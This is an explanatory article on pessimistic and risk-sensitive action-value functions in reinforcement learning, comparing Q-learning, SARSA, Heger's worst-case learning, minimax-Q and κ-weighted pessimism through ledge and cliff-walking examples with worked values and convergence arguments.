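# Risk-sensitive and pessimistic action-value functions in reinforcement learning

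## What an action's value assumes about later choices

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that makes decisions) learns from rewards and penalties which actions to take. Many methods rely on an action-value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect after taking each action in each situation. That total depends on what the agent and its environment do next, so computing it requires assumptions about both. The usual assumption is that the agent will always choose the best action from then on. Pessimistic action-value functions use worse assumptions, such as that the agent will sometimes blunder or that the environment will respond as badly as it can. Risk-sensitive ones give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

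One reason to use such functions is that a rare failure can do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) is motivated by power grids, transport networks and communication networks, where the failure of a few nodes, or an attack on them, can destabilise the whole system. A controller that learns only from normal operation may never encounter such a failure during training.

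### States, actions and rewards

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s,a) and a transition function P(s′|s,a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that affects what happens next.

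The boundary between agent and environment is partly a convention. Under the usual rule, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, even a robot's own motors. A wheel slip is then a chance event in the environment, while a decision to turn the wrong way is the agent's act. Both can do the same damage, but they enter the calculation of an action's value at different points.

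A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 at r₃ adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the return. If every episode is certain to end, γ can be 1, and the return is then the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

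The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, given an assumption about everything that follows. Suppose the assumption is that the agent follows the policy π. The values then satisfy the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what comes next. The equation contains two averages. The sum over s′ covers what the environment may do, weighted by P, and the sum over a′ covers what the agent may do once it gets there, weighted by π. For an agent that always chooses best, the sum over the agent's own actions gives way to a maximum:

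Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

The ordinary optimal value still averages over the environment's randomness, so it includes bad luck in proportion to its probability, but it assumes that every later choice is optimal.

### The "max" in Q-learning

An agent that knew P and R could solve these equations directly. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1989, does without that knowledge and learns from experience. After each step, in which the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, it adjusts one entry in its table of values:

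Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The bootstrap target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the next state's value. It is called "bootstrap" because the method corrects one estimate using another. Suppose the old value is 4, the reward is −1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 9, and there is no discounting. The target is then 8, and with α = 0.5 the new value is 6. If the next state also offered an action worth −100, the target would still be 8, because the maximum depends only on the best action's value.

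Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe this maximum as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from the next state. They proved that the learned values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards and a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and each entry's learning rates must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. They also sketched how the result extends to undiscounted problems, as long as the process is certain to end in an absorbing goal state.

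This guarantee holds whatever policy the agent uses to gather experience, provided that policy keeps trying every action in every state. But the values converge to the return of an agent that always acts optimally. The learning agent isn't guaranteed that return while it is still learning, and it usually gets less, because trying every action means taking bad ones on purpose. A common way to keep trying every action is the ε-greedy policy, which picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest value.

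### SARSA and Expected SARSA

SARSA is named after the five items in its update: state, action, reward, next state, and next action. Its bootstrap target is r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes in s′. If that action is an exploratory mistake, the target includes the resulting loss in estimated value.

Textbooks therefore call SARSA an on-policy method and Q-learning an off-policy one. Singh and colleagues write that off-policy methods may update their values using "hypothetical actions", while on-policy methods use only experience from the policy the agent is currently following. Since on-policy values depend on how the agent explores, a convergence proof for an on-policy method has to specify the exploration in more detail.

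Because SARSA uses a single sampled next action, its targets are noisy. Expected SARSA removes that noise by averaging over all next actions, each weighted by its probability under the current policy:

target = r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues report in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* that Expected SARSA converges under the same conditions as SARSA, and that its lower variance permits higher learning rates. In a deterministic environment its updates have zero variance, so the learning rate can be 1. If the policy is purely greedy, the weighted average of next-action values includes only the best action, and Expected SARSA is identical to Q-learning.

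### The ledge example

A small decision problem makes the difference easy to compute. An agent at a fork chooses either a ledge or a road. The ledge has three squares, and on each one the agent can go forward or step off. Stepping off ends the episode with a reward of −100. Going forward from the third square reaches the far end and gives a reward of 10. The road has no further choices and gives a reward of 5. All other moves give zero reward, every action has one possible result, and there is no discounting.

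In Q-learning, the third square is worth 10 because its better action is worth 10. The second square leads to the third, so it is also worth 10, and so is the first. Choosing the ledge therefore has an action value of 10, compared with 5 for the road.

Suppose instead that the agent picks a random action 5% of the time, with both actions equally likely, and that its value estimates account for this. It steps off each square with probability 0.025. Expected SARSA values the third square at 0.975 × 10 − 0.025 × 100 = 7.25. The second square is worth 0.975 × 7.25 − 2.5, or about 4.57, and the same calculation gives about 1.95 for the first.

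| Where the agent is | Value under Q-learning | Value under Expected SARSA, 5% random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Third square of the ledge | 10 | 7.25 |
| Second square | 10 | 4.57 |
| First square (the value of choosing the ledge) | 10 | 1.95 |
| Road | 5 | 5 |

The agent has three chances to slip, each with probability 2.5%, so it gets across with probability 0.975³ and otherwise falls. The ledge is therefore worth −100 + 110 × 0.975³ = 1.95, the same number as before, and Expected SARSA takes the road. If fewer than about 3.1% of actions are random, Expected SARSA chooses the ledge too.

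Each value is correct under a different assumption about whether the agent will keep exploring. If the designer switches exploration off after training, the agent will walk the ledge safely and collect 10, as Q-learning predicts. If the agent goes on exploring at 5%, its average return from the ledge will be 1.95, and an agent that uses the Q-learning value will keep choosing the worse option.

### Cliff walking

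The best-known demonstration of this effect is a somewhat larger problem of the same kind. In *Cliff Walking*, the version in Gymnasium (a software library of test environments), the agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, but stepping into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode.

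The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, while a detour along the top row takes 17. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the edge route, and SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning finds the better path but collects less reward per episode than SARSA during training, because exploratory moves occasionally send the agent over the edge.

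With four actions and ε = 0.1, any particular wrong move has a probability of 2.5%. On eleven of the thirteen moves along the edge, one particular wrong move lands in the cliff, so roughly a quarter of all crossings (1 − 0.975¹¹) will include a fall. SARSA's targets include those falls, and taking four extra moves avoids most of them while losing less reward than they would. Expected SARSA shares this advantage over Q-learning. If the designer gradually reduces ε to zero, all three methods settle on the edge route.

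A more extreme case appears in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test problems for safe behaviour. An agent on its way to a gold coin can drink whisky, which raises its exploration rate to 0.9 and makes most of its later moves random. Q-learning still values the state after the drink as though the agent would walk straight to the gold. SARSA learns from the random moves that follow and comes to rate drinking as a bad move.

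SARSA's values reflect the agent's real error rate and improve when that rate falls, so SARSA is not pessimistic. A value function is pessimistic when it assumes that the agent will act worse than it does, or that the environment will behave worse than can be expected.

### Where pessimism can enter

The Bellman equation has four points at which a designer can put such an assumption.

One assumption concerns the agent's own later actions. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value. A method can instead assume that the agent will take the worst available action, or mix the best and worst in fixed proportions. Klima and colleagues call the weight on the worst action κ and interpret it as the probability of losing control. No failure has to occur in training, because this probability is part of the agent's internal model and isn't estimated from data.

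Another is the environment's chance outcomes. The ledge example has none, so a method that is pessimistic only about chance values the ledge at 10, just as Q-learning does. Suppose a wind now blows the agent off on 1% of its forward moves. An agent that otherwise makes no mistakes can expect −100 + 110 × 0.99³ = 6.73 and should still take the ledge if only the average matters. A method that considers only the worst possible outcome scores the ledge at −100 and takes the road. In the slippery variant of cliff walking, according to EnvPool's *toy text* documentation, each action moves the agent in the intended direction or in one of the two perpendicular ones, all equally likely. A move to the right along the edge therefore ends in the cliff one time in three. Q-learning counts those falls in full because they come from the environment.

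Whether a failure counts as the agent's error or as a chance event in the environment can depend on how the designer formulates the problem. Klima and colleagues point out that one could add a marker to every state for who is in control, which would make a loss of control an ordinary chance event but double the number of states. They preferred to account for loss of control in the bootstrap target, where the designer sets the assumed failure rate explicitly and the agent can prepare for failures it has not yet seen.

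An agent can also be pessimistic about the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose it knows only that wind strikes on between 0 and 2% of moves on the ledge. At the worst rate, 2%, the ledge is worth 3.53, which is less than the road. Control engineers have long worked this way. In robust control, as Klima and colleagues describe it, the designer looks for a policy that stabilises every system in a set of possible systems.

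Caution can enter, lastly, through the learned estimate. A table entry of 10 may rest on thousands of crossings or on two, and the maximum in the Q-learning target is the same either way. The maximum also tends to be too high. If several actions are truly worth 0 and their estimates scatter around 0, the highest estimate will tend to be above 0. A cautious learner can lower a value for which it has little evidence, even in a problem like the original ledge, where the environment has no risk. More crossings would shrink that deduction but would not change how often the wind blows.

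## Planning for the worst outcome and for the agent's own worst action

In this literature, "worst case" can mean either the worst response the environment might make to an action, with the agent still choosing well afterwards, or the worst action the agent itself might choose on its next turn. Both meanings replace part of the Bellman equation with a minimum, and writers often group them together. The lecture slides *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Tosatto, 2018) present a method with a minimum over the agent's own actions as a way to soften one with a minimum over chance outcomes. In the ledge example, the two minimums lead to opposite choices.

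### Heger's worst-outcome value

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the expected value can be a treacherous basis for decisions. He proposed judging a policy by its worst-case total discounted cost instead. In terms of rewards, his worst-outcome value satisfies

Q̂(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ minₛ′ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′,a′)

where the minimum runs over every next state that has a probability above zero. The size of that probability no longer matters. A result that follows an action half the time and one that follows it once in a billion tries have equal standing, and the worse of the two sets the value. The maximum over the agent's own later actions is the same as in Q-learning.

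The learning rule, which Heger called Q̂-learning, is short:

Q̂(s,a) ← min{ Q̂(s,a), r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′,a′) }

After each step, the agent keeps the lower of the old entry and the new bootstrap target. Tosatto describes this as keeping a memory of the worst sample so far. The rule needs no learning rate because a single occurrence proves that a result is possible, whereas Q-learning has to average many noisy targets to account for how often each result occurs.

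Because the rule only lowers entries, every entry has to start at or above its true value. Suppose all the entries for the ledge example start at 0. The agent crosses safely and receives 10, but the minimum of 0 and 10 is 0, so the entry doesn't change. The road's entry stays at 0 for the same reason, and the agent never learns that one route is better than the other.

Now suppose the entries all start at 50. After the first crossing, the entry for going forward from the third square falls to 10. The entry for going forward from the second square stays at 50, because the agent has never tried stepping off the third square and still rates that action at 50. A greedy agent will therefore step off the next time it stands there. The entry for stepping off then drops to −100, and the 10 can pass back to the second square. The agent has to learn about the other two squares in the same way, so it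 falls three times before the value of choosing the ledge settles at 10. Those falls do no harm in a simulator, but on real equipment they could be the accidents the designer wanted to avoid.

Learning is also slow when the worst result is rare. If each crossing had a 1% chance of failing, an agent would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 crossings without a failure, and in that case it would still rate the ledge at 10. The first failure would lower the value to −100 permanently, even if the agent then made ten thousand safe crossings or the ledge was repaired. A faulty sensor reporting a fall that never happened would have the same effect.

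The one-way movement is a property of the criterion as well as of Heger's rule. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a newer algorithm for the same kind of problem, which records the next states that have followed each action and takes the minimum over that record. A next state missing from the record can only make the estimate too high. The paper proves that, over successive episodes, each estimate either falls to its true value or stays where it is.

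In exchange, the agent gets a guarantee that an average can't provide. If the Q̂ values are correct and the agent always takes the action with the highest one, its return will never be lower than the Q̂ value of its first action. The guarantee covers bad luck but not the agent's own mistakes. On the original ledge, Q̂ is 10, but an agent that picks 5% of its actions at random averages only 1.95.

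The guarantee can also be too weak to guide behaviour. Tosatto calls Q̂-learning "too pessimistic", and the slippery version of cliff walking illustrates the problem. The agent can make sure that it never falls by pushing against the left wall at the start and moving upwards whenever it is next to the edge. But it cannot make sure that it reaches the goal, because every move can slip sideways, including the last one. In the worst case it wanders forever and loses 1 per move, which is worth −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20 with a discount factor of 0.95. Every action that cannot end in the cliff has this same value, whether it leads towards the goal or away from it, so an agent using Q̂ will avoid the cliff but has no reason to head for the goal.

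### Acting on imperfect worst-outcome values

Most real problems have too many states for a table, so designers use a function approximator, such as a neural network, to estimate the values of many states from a limited number of parameters. These estimates are inexact, and learning may not converge to the correct values. In *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, Heger (1996) analyzed how much performance an agent loses by acting on such estimates. He extended earlier work on expected returns to tasks judged by their worst possible return, obtained new results for expected returns as well, and showed how the two kinds of task are related.

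For expected returns, a standard result limits the loss to 2γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the estimated value of any state. The same reasoning works for a minimum, because if every next-state value is within ε of its true value, so are their average and their minimum. The agent may then overrate the action it picks by up to γε and underrate the best action by up to γε, so it loses at most 2γε on a single choice. If it loses that much at every step, the discounted losses sum to 2γε/(1 − γ).

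With γ = 0.95 and errors of up to 1 point, the loss is at most 38 points. For an agent that maximises its worst-case return, this loss lowers the minimum return it can count on, so a guarantee of −20 could become −58. The typical loss may be far smaller.

The calculation takes ε as given, but Heger's update makes ε hard to control when a network supplies the estimates. The network's errors go in both directions, and the update can only lower values. If the network underestimates one state's value, the error can spread to the states that lead there, and the update cannot raise their values again. Q-learning averages over samples, so later samples can raise an estimate that is too low.

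### Expecting one's own worst action

Full pessimism puts the minimum at the agent's own next choice:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) minₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

Planning for the agent's own worst action still averages over the environment's randomness using the true probabilities, so a learned version needs a learning rate, as Q-learning does. Its bootstrap target is r + γ minₐ′ Q(s′,a′). Since the value of each next action also contains a minimum, this target assumes the agent takes the worst action at every later step. It is the extreme case, κ = 1, of methods that give weight κ to the worst action and 1 − κ to the best.

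The agent applies this assumption only to its later choices. In each state, it takes the available action with the highest value. The values therefore describe an agent that makes one good choice and then harms itself as much as it can for the rest of the episode, which the real agent never does. On the second square of the ledge, going forward is worth −100, because the value is calculated as if the agent will then step off the third square. If the agent does go forward, it has a choice between 10 and −100, and it takes the 10.

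Experience would correct this mismatch with SARSA, but not under full pessimism, where the target uses the worst available action whatever the agent does. Even after a thousand safe crossings, the value of the ledge stays at −100. Heger's value doesn't have this problem because it is based on the policy the agent follows and on bad luck that is at least possible.

### Two versions of the ledge

In the original ledge example nothing happens by chance, so Q̂ is 10, the same as under Q-learning. Full pessimism gives −100 because the agent could step off, so an agent using it would take the road.

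Now suppose a railing makes it impossible to step off, but the crossing as a whole has a 1% chance of failing, with the same reward of −100. The expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Full pessimism gives the same value because the agent has no later choice to get wrong, but Q̂ gives −100.

| Version of the ledge | Ordinary optimal value | Heger's Q̂ | Full pessimism about own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
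| Agent can step off, no chance events | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| Agent cannot step off, 1% chance of failure | 8.9 | −100 | 8.9 |
| Road, for comparison | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent using Q̂ crosses the open ledge but refuses the one with the railing, while a fully pessimistic agent does the reverse. A designer who asks for "worst-case" behaviour therefore has to specify which kind of failure to avoid. On the ledge with the railing, an agent that maximises average return should cross unless the chance of failure exceeds about 4.5%. An agent using Q̂ would refuse to cross even if that chance were one in a million.

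### When disaster is always within reach

Full pessimism works on the ledge because an agent that takes the road has no further choices, so it can't go wrong. Many problems have no such option. A driver can turn into oncoming traffic at almost any moment, and a robot arm can usually reach something fragile. If the agent could cause a catastrophe from every state, full pessimism predicts that it will, and its current action can only change how soon.

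Suppose that a catastrophe gives a reward of −100, all other rewards are zero, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the agent needs d moves before the fatal one, its state has a value of −100 × 0.95ᵈ, which is −95 for d = 1, about −60 for d = 10 and about −8 for d = 50. The agent will therefore move as far from the catastrophe as it can and stay there, whatever its task.

In the ordinary, non-slippery version of cliff walking, a fall gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start, so the worst possible behaviour is to fall on every move. With a discount factor of 0.95, this behaviour has a value of −100/(1 − 0.95) = −2,000. When action values are calculated back from that figure, the agent's best first three moves are all upwards, which takes it to the top-left corner. There, pushing against the wall has a value of about −1,633, compared with about −1,718 for moving right, because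 the top-row squares between the two corners are one move closer to a fall than the corners are. The agent therefore stays in the corner for ever, with a reward of −1 on each move.

The fully pessimistic agent never sets off for the goal because the reward for success hardly spreads to earlier states. In Q-learning, a good result raises the value of the state before it, then of the state before that, and so on back to the start. Under full pessimism, it raises a state's value only if every action available there is good. In cliff walking, stepping into the goal has a value of −1, easily the best in the grid, but that affects only an agent already on the square directly above the goal. From one square further back, the values are calculated as if the agent will turn round and walk to the cliff.

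Without discounting, even the preference for delay disappears. On the second square of the ledge, stepping off and going forward are both worth −100, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe action, even though it is two moves from a reward of 10. A discount factor of 0.95 would break the tie by making going forward worth −95. In cliff walking without discounting, every action except the final step into the goal can precede an endless series of falls, so the values of these actions all run to minus infinity and can't be used to rank them.

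These results are a strong reason not to use full pessimism as a general-purpose rule, but its assumption is reasonable in some problems. One example is a problem with safe regions, meaning states from which no sequence of the agent's own actions leads to harm.

The road is such a region, and so is a ledge with a railing and no wind. Suppose the agent can put up the railing before it sets out, which reduces its return by 2. Q-learning values the open ledge at 10 and the railed one at 8, so the agent doesn't build the railing. Full pessimism values the railed ledge at 8, the road at 5 and the open ledge at −100, so the agent builds the railing and crosses. This is also the best choice on average for an agent that picks 5% of its actions at random. Full pessimism is useful here because it favours actions that remove the agent's later opportunities to do harm. It works less well if the agent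 can lose reward by wasting time in the safe region, because the calculation then assumes that it will.

The assumption is also correct if an attacker permanently takes control after the current action. Every later choice would then be hostile, and the minimum would describe those choices accurately. This is an extreme case, since in most contests the agent keeps choosing its own actions while an opponent works against it.

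### Minimax-Q and real opponents

In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman developed a version of Q-learning for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. He treated these as Markov games, which extend the Markov decision process to several agents whose actions jointly determine the rewards and the next state. Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he wanted to apply reinforcement learning to "sumo", a video game that his mentor David Ackley had designed.

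Each entry in the table now records the opponent's action o as well as the agent's own: Q(s,a,o). The value of a state is

V(s) = max over π of minₒ Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a,o)

In minimax-Q, the agent chooses its action probabilities to maximize its expected result against the opponent's most damaging reply. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s,a,o) towards r + γV(s′) at an ordinary learning rate. It therefore averages over chance, as Q-learning does, and takes the minimum only over the opponent's actions. It still assumes that the agent will make the best choices available to it in later steps.

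The probabilities matter because both players move at the same time. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can beat any fixed choice, but an agent that plays each option with probability one third can expect to break even against anyone. Minimax-Q finds such mixtures by solving a linear program at every update. In games with alternating turns, such as draughts, the agent can simply choose the action whose minimum value over the opponent's replies is highest.

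Littman points out that Heger's criterion has the same form, with the environment's random transitions in the role of the opponent. The minimum is a fair prediction of what will happen against a skilled opponent, who looks for the most damaging move and plays it whenever possible. It is a worse prediction when the damage comes from a random event, such as wind that strikes 1% of the time.

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple soccer game. Two players move on a 4 × 5 grid, and a player who tries to enter the other's square loses the ball to the player standing there. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning, for a million steps each. One policy of each kind learned against an opponent that moved at random, and the other learned against a copy of its own algorithm. He then tested each policy against a random player, a player that followed hand-written rules, and a "challenger"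 trained by Q-learning to beat that policy, which stayed fixed.

| Policy | Games won against random player | Against hand-written rules | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

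The results against the challengers show why minimax-Q takes the minimum over the opponent's actions. Neither Q-learning policy won a game against a challenger trained to beat it, while the minimax-Q policies won more than a third. A perfect minimax policy would win half, because the game is fair, so a million steps of training hadn't been enough for full convergence. A Q-learning policy did best against the hand-written rules, but Littman found that it had by luck learned a defence that worked perfectly against those rules.

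Part of the gap comes from Q-learning's predictability. It finds policies that always make the same move in the same situation, and in this game every such attack has a perfect defence. Littman attributes the zeros largely to this. The experiment included no method that randomized its moves without assuming the worst of the opponent, so its results can't separate the benefit of pessimism from the benefit of unpredictability.

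Caution also slowed scoring against a weak opponent. In 100,000 steps against the random player, the Q-learning policy trained on that player completed 11,300 games. The minimax-Q policy trained on the same player, which prepared for an ideal opponent, completed 6,500. Both policies won nearly all of their games.

Littman notes that some undiscounted games have no optimal strategy, because a player does best to put off risky moves indefinitely. In his soccer game he used a discount factor of 0.9, which makes an early goal worth more than a late one and so encourages the players to attack. Under full pessimism, the same factor encourages delay, because the agent expects only a catastrophe, and a later catastrophe counts for less.

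Littman argues that an opponent could deliberately teach a learning agent a poor policy and then exploit that policy. This is his reason for keeping the minimum over the opponent's actions, though he accepts up to a point that an agent can do without it if it keeps learning and adjusting to its opponent. A fixed minimax policy gives up some easy wins, but an opponent cannot train it to play worse.

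## Giving bad actions a probability

Q-learning values the next state by its best action, and full pessimism values it by its worst. Softened pessimism divides the weight between the two:

V(s) = (1 − κ) maxₐ Q(s,a) + κ minₐ Q(s,a)

The bootstrap target is then r + γV(s′), and the rest of the learning rule matches Q-learning. The designer chooses κ, the probability that the worst available action will follow at each later step. Setting κ to 0 gives Q-learning, and setting it to 1 gives full pessimism. In the earlier single-update example, the reward was −1 and the next state had one action worth 9 and another worth −100, so Q-learning's target was 8. With κ = 0.01, the next state is worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.91 and the target is 6.91. With κ = 0.1, the target is −2.9.

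Gaskett introduced this rule in *Reinforcement learning under circumstances beyond its control* (2003) as β-pessimistic Q-learning, with β in place of κ. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present it as a compromise between the optimism of Q-learning and the pessimism of minimax methods, and they group it with Heger's Q̂-learning. The grouping is a little misleading, because Gaskett's minimum runs over the agent's own actions, so at β = 1 the rule becomes full pessimism and not Heger's rule. (The update printed in the survey also omits the usual subtraction of the old value, without which the entries would not settle.)

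*Balanced Q-learning* (2021) uses the same formula, a weighted mix of a maximum and a minimum, to offset the overestimation that the maximum causes. It adjusts the weight during learning and uses it to correct this error, not to represent a probability.

### The ledge at different values of κ

On the third square of the ledge, the agent can go forward for 10 or step off for −100. With κ = 0.01, the square is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. The second square is worth 0.99 × 8.9 − 1 = 7.81, and the first is worth 0.99 × 7.81 − 1 = 6.73. In general, choosing the ledge is worth −100 + 110(1 − κ)³, because the agent gets across only if it keeps control on all three squares.

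| κ | Third square | Second square | First square (the value of choosing the ledge) | Choice, with the road worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Ledge |
| 0.01 | 8.90 | 7.81 | 6.73 | Ledge |
| 0.02 | 7.80 | 5.64 | 3.53 | Road |
| 0.05 | 4.50 | −0.73 | −5.69 | Road |
| 1 | −100 | −100 | −100 | Road |

The agent switches to the road when κ passes about 0.0154. If it is already on the ledge, it goes forward at every κ below 1. Under full pessimism without discounting, it was indifferent on the second square because both actions were worth −100. Even a small weight on the best action breaks that tie, because the reward of 10 then contributes to the values of earlier squares.

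In this example, setting κ too low can lose much more reward than setting it too high. An agent that never loses control but plans for κ = 0.05 takes the road and loses 5. An agent that plans for κ = 0.01 but actually steps off each square 5% of the time takes the ledge, averages −5.69 and loses more than 10 compared with taking the road. With a higher true rate, the loss could approach 105. This is a reason to round κ up when the agent has a safe alternative with a decent reward, such as the road, but rounding up is less attractive without one.

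The ledge also had a value of 6.73 in the first section, when wind struck 1% of forward moves. Similarly, κ = 0.025 gives the value that Expected SARSA found with 5% random actions. The numbers agree because each square has only one good action and one bad one, so every kind of error has the same result. They differ in cliff walking, which has four actions. If 10% of moves are random, the move into the cliff is chosen 2.5% of the time, whereas κ = 0.1 gives it a probability of 10%.

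An agent can prepare for loss of control without ever losing it, but it still has to learn what the bad actions do. Suppose the table starts at zero and the agent has crossed the ledge without stepping off. Its entry for stepping off the third square is still 0, so with κ = 0.01 it values that square at 9.9. The value falls to 8.9 only after the agent has stepped off once while exploring. The agent therefore has to experience the damage, unless the designer enters the bad value in the table beforehand or the agent learns in a simulator.

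### A weighted sum over controllers

Klima and colleagues describe their method as comparable to Gaskett's, but they treat the formula as one case of a wider family, which they call the κ-operator. They start from a set C of control policies. One of these is the agent's own policy, and the others might represent an attacker or a faulty component. At each step, policy σ has control with probability p(σ|s), which can depend on the state. The value of a state is then

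V(s) = Σ_σ p(σ|s) Σₐ σ(a|s) Q(s,a)

The inner sum is the state's value if σ picks the next action, and the outer sum averages over who is in control. Suppose that on the third square of the ledge, an attacker has control 1% of the time, a fault that produces random actions has control 2% of the time, and the agent has control otherwise. The agent's choice is worth 10, the attacker's is worth −100, and a random action is worth −45 on average, so the square is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 − 0.02 × 45 = 7.8. This is the same value that κ = 0.02 gives, because half of the random actions are harmless.

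The agent needs only one table of values, because the attacker takes the action with the lowest Q in that same table. Minimax-Q instead needs an entry for every combination of the two players' actions. Klima and colleagues compare their attacker to the one in security games, which are models that researchers use to plan patrols. In those games, the attacker observes the defender's strategy and then picks the best response to it.

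With one agent and one attacker, the general form yields two learning methods. Q(κ) is Gaskett's rule. Expected SARSA(κ) replaces the maximum with the average over the agent's current policy, exploration included:

V(s) = (1 − κ) Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + κ minₐ Q(s,a)

Expected SARSA(κ) combines the errors from exploration with those represented by κ. With 5% random actions and κ = 0.01, the chance of stepping off each square is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.025, or about 3.5%. The ledge is then worth −1.07, compared with 6.73 under Q(κ) with the same κ. In Expected SARSA(κ), κ should therefore exclude the agent's exploratory mistakes, because the average over the policy already counts them. As exploration fades, the target of Expected SARSA(κ) approaches that of Q(κ). As κ goes to zero, Expected SARSA(κ) becomes Expected SARSA and Q(κ) becomes Q-learning.

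Klima and colleagues also extend the operator to two agents that share a reward and choose their actions jointly. With probability κ, an attacker takes control of one of them, each equally likely. In the Q(κ) version, the value after an attack on the first agent is min over a₁ of max over a₂ of Q(s,a₁,a₂). The partner moves last in this formula and can adjust to the attack, although the paper describes an all-knowing attacker that moves last. Suppose two agents earn 10 if they both turn the same way and −100 if they don't. With κ = 0.02, the formula gives 10, because the partner always matches the attacked agent's turn. If the attacker moved last, the value would be 7.8. In the Expected SARSA(κ) version, the attacker responds to the partner's actual policy, so the value is also 7.8 if the partner always turns left.

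### Why the values settle

A Bellman equation that mixes max and min has exactly one solution when there is discounting, but could otherwise have none or several.

If no entry differs by more than d between two tables of action values, then in any state the two tables' maxima also differ by at most d. The best action in the first table has a value at most d lower in the second, so the second table's maximum is at most d below the first's, and the same argument holds with the tables swapped. Similar reasoning shows that the minima differ by at most d. An operation that never enlarges the distance between two tables is called a non-expansion, and a weighted average of non-expansions is also a non-expansion, because (1 − κ)d + κd = d. For example, if a state's two actions have values 10 and −100 in one table and 8 and −99 in the other, the largest difference is 2. With κ = 0.01, the state's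 values are 8.9 and 6.93, which differ by 1.97.

The rest of the update averages over next states, adds a reward that is the same for both tables, and multiplies by γ. Averaging cannot increase the distance d between the tables, and the reward cancels out, so after one update of every entry the tables differ by at most γd. If both tables were solutions, the update would leave them unchanged, so d ≤ γd. When γ is below 1, this requires d = 0, so there is at most one solution. Repeated updates also bring any starting table closer to the solution. With γ = 0.95, fourteen sweeps through the table more than halve the largest error.

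A learning agent doesn't update the whole table at once and sees only sampled next states. For this case, Klima and colleagues use a theorem by Szepesvári and Littman that covers Q-learning with any non-expansion in place of the maximum. Q(κ) therefore converges with probability 1 for every fixed κ, under the same kind of conditions on rewards and learning rates as ordinary Q-learning. Expected SARSA(κ) also converges if the exploration rate stays fixed, because an average over ε-greedy actions is a non-expansion. Klima and colleagues expect that it still converges to the robust values if exploration fades while κ stays fixed, but they don't prove this. In a separate proof, they show that both methods converge to the ordinary optimal values as κ shrinks to zero, provided that Expected SARSA(κ) also becomes greedy in the limit.

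The argument for a fixed κ requires γ < 1, but neither their experiments nor the ledge example uses discounting. The ledge values are still finite because every episode ends within a few moves, and they can be computed by working backwards from the end. Cliff walking has no limit on the number of moves, but the goal can be reached from any square in at most fourteen. An agent that heads for the goal therefore always has a chance of at least (1 − κ)¹⁴ of getting there without interference. For any κ below 1, it eventually arrives and the values stay finite. At κ = 1, the chance of avoiding interference is zero and the values go to minus infinity, as they did under full pessimism.

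### A limit on the effect of κ

How far can softened pessimism move the values? Write Q* for the ordinary optimal values, Qκ for the softened ones, and D for the largest gap under Q* between the best and the worst action in any one state. If the agent applies one softened update to Q*, the value of each next state drops by κ times the gap in that state, so no entry drops by more than γκD. An ordinary update would have left Q* unchanged. Now let d be the largest difference between Q* and Qκ. It has two parts: the drop from this one update, and the difference that was already there, which the update shrinks by a factor of γ. Therefore

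d ≤ γκD + γd, and so d ≤ γκD/(1 − γ)

The term γκD is the one-step version of the limit. A term of the same form appears in Klima and colleagues' proof that Q(κ) becomes ordinary Q-learning as κ approaches zero.

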